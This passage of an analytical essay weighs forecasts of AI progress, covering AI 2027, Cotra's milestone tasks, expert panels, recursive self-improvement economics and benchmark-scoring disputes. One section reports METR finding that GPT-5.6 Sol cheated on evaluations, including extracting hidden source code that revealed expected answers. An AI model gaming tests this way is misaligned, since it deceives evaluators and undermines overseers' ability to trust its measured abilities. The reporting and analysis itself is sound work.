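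If the pace stayed constant, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. In February, they adjusted for this and moved the takeoff implied by a 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, up to a year later than simple extrapolation suggested.

Outsiders have graded *AI 2027* at least as favorably as the people who wrote it. Roughly six months after the scenario was published, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put reality about one month behind it, a pace of around 83%. In April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) counted 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Four were behind, 13 were still emerging and nine were too early to test. Leaving out those last 22 would raise the share to 87%, so any single percentage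 from the tracker depends on how it treats predictions that haven't clearly come true or failed.

Readers have also complained that some predictions were too vague to grade. In the scenario, companies update their models "frequently", which one commenter on the AI Futures Project blog had taken to mean every day or week. The authors gave themselves credit for much less frequent updates.

Grading other forecasts raises the same problem. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) checks eight major predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so later readers can check whether the standards have shifted.

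The State of AI Report grades its own predictions every year. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on "a major leaderboard". The State of AI Report (2026) counted this as correct because Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came first on a web development ranking in July 2026, though it acknowledged that the model didn't lead overall. The grade fits the prediction's wording, but the result is weak evidence that China has caught up.

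### Ajeya Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra, whose Biological Anchors report had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey but still made some large errors. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that she had overestimated scores on nearly every test and had predicted $17 billion in revenue, a little over half the actual figure. People are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

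For 2026 she added practical tasks. In January she picked five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. In August she assessed AI's progress on them in Planned Obsolescence.

| Field | Task given about 80% | On 13 August | Task given about 20% | On 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
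| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a longer film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not yet |
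| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done "in spirit" |

She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A crude count gives a similar answer. She expected AI to manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of December, so with about 60% of the time gone, it should have managed about three. It had managed four, or roughly 30% more than expected, including the visual novel and the mathematics paper. Counting only the two clear successes would put AI behind her forecast.

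The mathematics paper was doubtful because AI had found new proofs but might not have been able to explain them well enough for a journal. Cotra gave AI the benefit of the doubt because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics when she wrote the prediction. She used two AI models for much of the checking, and their answers about the birthday party differed. One answer was that somebody had probably had AI organise such a party without publicising it. The other, which Cotra leaned towards, was that nobody had.

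Cotra chose to look again in August because AI had just solved a string of mathematical problems, so checking at her original deadline of 31 December is a fairer test.

### What the expert panel expected

The panel whose median expert puts AGI in 2050 has also made short-run forecasts, and early results suggest that it expects too little progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best AI score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

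The experts were probably too cautious, but the apparent jump of five years' expected progress within weeks makes their error look larger than it was, because the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the 14% forecast amounts to about two. A reader of the institute's post noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would still get five or more out of 15 right about one time in twenty, assuming that each problem is an independent trial. The question also counts the best score by any model on any set, so there are several chances for a lucky high score.

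They also forecast METR's time horizon. In spring 2026, AI had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that more than seven months of the year remained.

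The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. That was METR's estimate when it first published the trend in 2025, so the forecast was defensible. In effect, the experts assumed that the faster progress of the past two years wouldn't continue.

The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters' 2024 performance on ForecastBench, a test of predicting events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably drawn level. The question is still open, because the margins of error are wide and the forecasts were about AI beating superforecasters rather than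 matching them, but the later dates now look too late.

Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts in 2022, but by 2026 they gave slightly earlier dates than the experts for ForecastBench, eight-hour software tasks and AGI. They may have learned from their mistakes. However, the groups' members have changed since 2022, so comparing the same people over time is more informative.

In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how important AI would be by 2040. They used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two averages roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 levels to 0.17.

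This is a modest example of the convergence that the 2023 adversarial collaboration mostly failed to find. But the two groups had never been far apart, and most individuals changed little. Of all participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one.

### From short-run accuracy to long-run trust

The institute hoped its 2022 tournament would show whose long-run views deserved more weight. If the most accurate participants had been much more worried about AI than the rest, other people would have had a reason to worry too. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. The institute concluded that the accuracy scores so far provide little evidence about whose long-run views are most credible.

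The tournament could still have missed a modest link between skill and beliefs about long-run risk, though probably not a strong one. Luck affects a person's score on 38 questions, which makes any real correlation look smaller. If only 30% of the variation in these scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.14 (0.25 × √0.3). With 169 people, a correlation usually has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant.

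The scores also combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices, nuclear weapons and other subjects. Someone could be very good at forecasting energy markets and have no special insight into AI. A score based only on the AI questions would be more relevant, but there were so few of them, and their outcomes tended to move together, so it would mostly measure who had expected faster progress in general.

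AI Digest's survey was more relevant to the timelines dispute. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The earlier group made bolder predictions about test scores, but the two groups were almost equally accurate. For accuracy, the earlier group averaged −0.014 and the later group 0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, with higher scores better. If there were no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

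The tie doesn't mean that short and long timelines are equally plausible, because few respondents had timelines close to the panel's median of 2050, let alone the still longer timeline of Narayanan and Kapoor. Half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four in five of the later group expected them in the 2030s. People who follow AI Digest had chosen to take an interest in rapid AI progress, and the survey had no matching group of sceptics. Its good forecasts of test scores may therefore reflect how closely the respondents followed AI, whatever their timelines.

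People can also agree on next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued for timelines of several decades. He and Lifland differ largely over whether tests of this kind show how close AI is to doing whole jobs. If AI does very well on a test they both expected it to master, neither has much reason to change his timeline.

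A similar objection applies to *AI 2027*. A reader of Second Thoughts described it as two stories, one in which AI improves fairly normally until early 2027, and one in which it suddenly takes over most office work. Every prediction graded so far comes from the first story. Both camps expected much the same from those years, so a high grade is only weak evidence that *AI 2027* is right about what comes next. A very low grade would have been more informative, since it would have suggested a poor understanding of even the near future.

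In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could fire all its researchers and slow down by less than a quarter, and a 5% chance that AI would beat the best human experts in every field. When the easier milestones came sooner than she expected, she wrote that she shouldn't "mechanically increase" these probabilities. She had chosen the milestone tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at such tasks than at the messier work of running a research programme. Several people whose views she respects had also told her in January that she was expecting too much, and she still counted that as a reason for caution.

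The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. The result would favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1 if he doesn't. The institute also plans to check whether the people who forecast best over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk, which would test the link between accuracy and those views over a longer period than any test so far.

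## Which evidence would separate an acceleration from gradual progress

Test scores have done little to separate the two camps. The table compares what their views imply for six indicators up to the end of 2028. The acceleration column follows the AI Futures Project and the gradual column follows Narayanan and Kapoor. Neither camp published a forecast for every row, so some entries are only inferences from its arguments.

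| Indicator | Acceleration | Gradual progress | Do they part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | AI matches or beats experts on nearly all existing tests | The same | No |
| Real-world reliability | Patchy at first, then much better once AI runs AI research | Improves slowly, field by field, through use | Only after AI takes over AI research |
| Speed of AI research | AI multiplies it, and the multiplier keeps growing | AI helps more each year, but other limits hold back the pace | Yes, and soonest |
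| AI companies' revenue | Keeps growing severalfold a year | Grows fast, then slows as the easy uses run out | Weakly, until about 2028 |
| Adoption by firms | Very fast at AI companies, slower in factories | Slow wherever mistakes are costly | Partly |
| Employment | Most people keep their jobs until AI can do nearly everything | Jobs shift towards specifying and supervising AI's work | Only late |

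### Why high test scores settle so little

AI systems now take only months to master tests that were meant to last for years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In one such test, CORE-Bench, an AI system has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped create CORE-Bench, have not changed their view.

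They had argued from the start that tests mostly measure what language models happen to be good at. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their example of the American bar exam, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10%. The exam tests legal knowledge much more than the skills of a working lawyer, which are harder to examine. In their view, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work.

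Suppose AI has a 95% chance of mastering nearly all of today's tests by the end of 2028 under the acceleration view, and an 85% chance under the gradual view. Success would shift the odds towards acceleration by a factor of only about 1.1, while failure would shift them towards gradual progress by a factor of 3. A failure would therefore be much more informative than another success.

Even then, Narayanan and Kapoor might not claim to have been proved right. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, but they replied that anyone persuaded by that disappointment possibly hadn't understood the thesis, which doesn't depend on how good any one model is.

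### How the feedback loop would work

The two views disagree most directly about what happens when AI helps to build better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break this loop into steps. More capable AI adds to research effort, alongside human researchers and the computers that run their experiments. That effort produces better algorithms, which need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. These algorithms make the next model more capable, and the loop starts again.

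The loop weakens if good ideas become harder to find, because each new improvement then takes more effort than the last. Cunningham and his co-authors, who are mostly economists, therefore ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens if

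r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, e is how much research effort each extra point of AI capability adds, and c is how many points of capability come from better algorithms. Capability is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They put c at 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. With these values, e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

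Nobody has measured e properly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points puts e at about 9% a point (ln 4 / 16). Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, and they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though apparently getting stronger.

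At 9%, an extra point of capability leads to enough new research to add another 0.56 points. Those lead to 0.32 more, then 0.18, and the total levels off at about 2.3 points. At 15%, each point would lead to another point, so the total would keep growing without levelling off.

AI can therefore speed up its own development a lot without the pace rising indefinitely. On these figures, progress would settle at about 2.3 times the pace that people and computing power could sustain without the loop. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which such a loop might produce. A second doubling, without a matching rise in staff, computing power or spending, would be much stronger evidence for acceleration.

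The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. That would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI models that write code had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and progress isn't keeping up, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

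In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply that less than doubling its strength would be enough. Much of this gap could come from how much one trusts self-reported productivity. In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures, each point adds only 2% to 4%, and the loop would have to be about 4 to 7 times stronger.

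The loop could also strengthen quickly. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, relays Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went within about three years from failing at four-digit sums to solving a Millennium Prize problem. If Patel is right, an average over the past 16 points is weak evidence about the next five.

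### What could stall it

When one part of a job gets faster, the other parts limit how much faster the whole job can get. If writing code takes half of a project's time, an AI that writes it instantly can only double the project's speed. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into it because people now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

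Computing power is probably the most serious limit on acceleration. By one estimate, 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other development work rather than final training runs. An AI that thinks of ten times as many experiments won't help much if the company can't run more of them. Some researchers also argue that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, which AI may or may not be able to produce.

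Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, better engineering can at most double its speed. AI could therefore produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the easy improvements run out. A judge who sees the condition met in 2027 can't assume it will still hold in 2028.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the strength of the feedback, the growing difficulty of the research, and the delay between an improvement and the extra research it makes possible. If a company needs six months to train and test each new model, even a very strong feedback loop would complete only two cycles a year, and its early stages might look like ordinary progress.

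### Measuring AI's effect on AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

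*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it. Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to judge that product's importance, and a shared bias could affect both stages.

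The index also measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. Suppose the 26% refers to research time, and Claude does that part instantly while everything else takes as long as before. Research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The jump since February may also exaggerate the change in Claude. If many tasks were already near the top of AL3, a modest improvement could have pushed them all into AL4.

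Other internal figures have similar weaknesses. Anthropic points out that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so outsiders have to depend on evidence from the companies. Anthropic says that the code its average engineer adds each day grew about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026, but eight times as much code needn't mean eight times as much progress. It also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, and Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. This comparison is more relevant, because choosing the right experiment saves computing power as well as time.

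### The METR developer trial

The best reason to distrust self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

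The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Instead, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a plausible range of about 2% to 39% longer. Even afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The trial tested early-2025 tools on people who knew their code unusually well, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do now. But its finding about self-reports may still apply. The programmers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimate by as much, the fourfold gain they report is actually 2.7-fold, and the 9% per point in Cunningham's calculation falls to about 6%.

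METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools. It estimated that AI made programmers from the original trial about 20% faster and new recruits about 4% faster, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought both figures were too low. Programmers who found AI most useful were reluctant to take part because they would have had to do some work without it, and others held back the tasks they most wanted its help with.

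This problem will get worse as fewer people are willing to work without AI. Researchers could avoid it by comparing two models, so that nobody has to give up AI. A company could give a new model to a random half of its research teams a month early and see how much more they achieve than the teams with the old one. This would come close to measuring e directly. Cunningham and colleagues include an experiment on the benefits of extra capability among the data they most want.

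### Is progress speeding up?

Another approach is to measure how fast AI improves, regardless of how the work gets done. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The feedback loop can't explain much of that change, because the change began almost a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. If AI is now accelerating its own development, the rate should rise again. According to Noahpinion, Naam found no sign of such a rise by September 2026.

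METR's November report found an acceleration in Anthropic's private capability index, which outsiders can't check. METR and Naam may both be right. Naam wrote two months earlier, and one company can speed up without the industry's best score rising as quickly, especially if it delays releasing its strongest models.

METR also said it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration that began in late 2025. That answers part of the doubt about Anthropic's spending. But final training runs may use only a small share of a company's research compute, so faster growth in compute for experiments could still explain some of the improvement. METR calls its figure of about 80% for AI's share a guess.

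Spending is a useful check because, if AI is making research more productive, each point of capability should start to need less human labour and computing power. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found instead that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. People who expect acceleration should expect this trend to reverse within a few years, while those who expect gradual progress should expect it to continue until funding runs short.

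### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR published a small pilot study, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, on whether AI progress would become three times as fast. It measured progress by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Eight experts and ten superforecasters gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

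The median expert gave the event a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. If it happens, the odds should shift towards the experts' view by a factor of 2.5. If it doesn't, they should shift towards the superforecasters' view by a factor of only 1.15.

A threefold acceleration is a very demanding test. If half of all progress comes from algorithms, as *AI 2027* assumes, and computing power keeps growing at its usual pace, research on algorithms would have to go five times as fast to triple the overall rate of progress. The multiplier of 3 that *AI 2027* gives for January 2027 would only double that rate. Progress could therefore match the scenario at that date and still fail the test.

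The participants also said how they would react to several pieces of evidence. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts would be at 20.5% and the superforecasters at 18%. METR concludes that such evidence would resolve most of their disagreement. But this is only true if AI succeeds. Suppose the superforecasters think success is 30% likely. For their overall forecast to be 8%, they must fall to about 4% if AI fails, while the experts would stay near 20%. The gap would then grow from 12 points to about 16. (These are group medians, so the calculation is only a rough guide.)

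A very high score on RE-Bench, whose problems take a person about a day, would barely have changed either group's views, because many participants already expected it by 2027. Project length seems to matter, though a month-long project also leaves more room for originality and planning.

Even if the forecasters had agreed about the speed of progress, they would still have disagreed about its effects. METR asked about extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median expert gave each event a probability above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The exact medians don't mean much, because there were only 18 participants and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude.

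### Firms, revenue and jobs

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About 4% said yes in September 2023, and about 10% did two years later. The share then rose to about 18% when the bureau broadened the question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it for any business function. Anyone who missed the change in wording would think adoption had suddenly almost doubled.

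The series also counts a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that AI agents largely run. Hours of use would be more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take decades to approve an official system, but 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. More importantly, the project's argument depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, so slow adoption at ordinary firms is weak evidence against it. Very fast adoption, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences, would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

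So far AI's effect on most firms looks small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies about 0.6% less labour. These results fit gradual progress well, but they also fit an acceleration that has so far been confined to AI laboratories.

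AI companies' revenue has grown much faster, at around threefold a year, and it beat most forecasts in 2025. The two views don't clearly disagree about revenue yet. If the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI tripled every year from the end of 2025, it would reach about $820 billion a year by the end of 2028. That would count against the view that firms will adopt AI slowly. But fast revenue growth doesn't show that the research loop is working, because revenue pays for more chips, which make AI better even if AI does none of the research.

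Employment is the slowest indicator. Noahpinion observes that AI is improving in every kind of mental work, yet the world remains much the same apart from a boom in building data centres. In their joint essay, both camps expected this to last into early 2029, so steady employment until then would do little to support either side.

### Results that would embarrass each view by 2028

The acceleration view would look weak if, at the end of 2028, Epoch's index were still rising by about 15 points a year, each point cost more than before, and no AI company could do without its human researchers. It would look weaker still if AI had been doing most research tasks for two years, because the feedback loop between AI and AI research would have had time to speed up progress.

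Defenders of the acceleration view could still say that a slowdown had interfered, or that chips had held AI back for longer than they expected. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that the loop would begin within two to ten years, or as late as 2035. But its forecasters couldn't cite that range without admitting that their November 2026 forecast had been overconfident.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Short of strong AGI, the failure of this prediction would be the most embarrassing result for them. The best AI systems probably match superforecasters already, so the prediction may fail well before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that matching isn't outperforming, or that a team with good software would still win. But the prediction would be hard to defend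 if AI clearly and repeatedly beat such teams.

They also predicted that AI would keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. If most American hospitals let AI choose treatments without a doctor's approval by 2028, that prediction would be wrong too. A burst of progress inside AI companies would count much less against their view, because they have always said that fast research needn't lead to fast effects.

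Cunningham and colleagues think the most likely near-term acceleration is a narrow one, in fields such as programming and mathematics where a computer can check the answer. Kokotajlo could then cite fast progress in the laboratories and Narayanan slow change in hospitals, and each could claim to have been right. They disagree more clearly about whether automated research can produce AI that learns from less experience. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades of testing on real roads. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some passably after ten or twenty hours, and sees no reason why AI shouldn't learn as quickly. If AI mostly runs AI research by 2028 but still needs years of practice in each new job, progress in the laboratory will seem unable to spread to the wider economy the way Kokotajlo expects. If it can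 learn an unfamiliar job in a few weeks, Narayanan and Kapoor will have lost their main reason for expecting that spread to take decades.

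## Who decides whether a milestone has been reached

Suppose an AI company announces in 2028 that AI now runs most of its research. Kokotajlo and Narayanan could agree about every task the AI had done and still disagree about whether the announcement was true, because "runs" and "most" can mean several things. Someone would have to decide whether it was, and that decision could matter as much as the evidence. The same problem came up in 2026 with two much simpler measurements.

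### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how AI copes with something new. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember.

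The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far above its best score with the standard harness.

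There are good arguments for both scores. The standard harness allows fair comparisons between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that people remember what they have just tried. The adapter therefore arguably makes the test more like the one people took. It is a mistake, however, to compare a score from one setup with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage did this when it compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, which had used the standard harness.

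If one forecaster had given a 60% chance that Astra would score at least 90%, and another had given 20%, the odds favoring the first forecaster over the second would triple under one harness and halve under the other. The results would differ by a factor of six even though nobody disputes either score.

Even a question about a single number can have this problem. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) covered an earlier version of the test and resolved to 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. The model scored 87.5% using an enormous amount of computing power, but only 75.7% within the test's cost limit.

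The argument over whether Astra is AGI was worse because people were not using the same test, so running ARC-AGI-3 again would not help them agree. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that AGI had arrived, because its games have fixed rules and the real world is much messier. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows. A researcher quoted by Information Age would not call Astra AGI because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge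 it by.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that preceded Astra, at a 50% success rate. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which Sol cheated.

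| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Under the most generous rule, it was far ahead of both. The estimates under the two rules, 11.3 hours and 270 hours, are about 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than two and a half years of progress at METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months.

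The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for anyone who wants to know what work they can safely hand over. It may understate what Sol can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it legitimately. Counting cheating as success may overstate Sol's ability. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating isn't neutral either, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. This is why the range extends to more than five years of full-time work.

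METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. From these it judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. That judgment may well be right, but a forecaster whose prediction depended on METR's figure would have had no clear result to score.

### Metaculus's two definitions

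The Metaculus questions try to avoid such arguments by listing criteria. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is an early version of the question about "weakly general" AI. It requires a single system that can do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner Prize;
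- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader knows what a word such as "it" refers to;
- match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten SAT papers in training;
- learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said AI had met all but the last of these. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT. Those are three different systems, and the rules require a single one. Newer models can presumably do all three, but without a demonstration nobody has to accept that they can.

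A model that can prove new theorems could still fail the SAT condition, which is about school mathematics, because of its training data. Developers train their models on huge collections of internet text, which almost certainly include more than ten SAT papers, and they rarely publish what those collections contain. The Turing test has a similar flaw, because a judge can identify a commercial chatbot, however intelligent it is, by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse.

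A system could also meet a question's written criteria without having the ability they were meant to test. The 2020 question writers chose tasks they thought would need general ability, but a developer could train a model on *Montezuma's Revenge* and similar games just to meet the criteria. The model would then count as weakly general even if it couldn't learn an unfamiliar game.

The question about the "first general AI system" has stricter criteria. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces them, and they include a two-hour Turing test with hostile questions, images and sound, a score of at least 90% on a broad exam, and the assembly of a model Ferrari. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot hand would transform the economy without meeting them. A system could also meet them all and still be unable to learn a new job. The few traders on Manifold's *Is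 Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the criteria proving too weak. That market will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets the criteria AGI, which brings back the vagueness the criteria were meant to remove.

Both questions were still open in July 2026. Between autumn 2025 and that July, the median date for the weaker milestone on Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) moved from October 2027 to August 2028. The date for the stronger milestone moved earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032. The later date for the easier milestone is odd, given how quickly AI is improving. Part of the reason may be that any broad forecast moves later as years pass without the milestone being reached. Forecasters may also be predicting when someone will bother to run an old video game test, or when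 Metaculus will accept the result, rather than when AI will be good enough.

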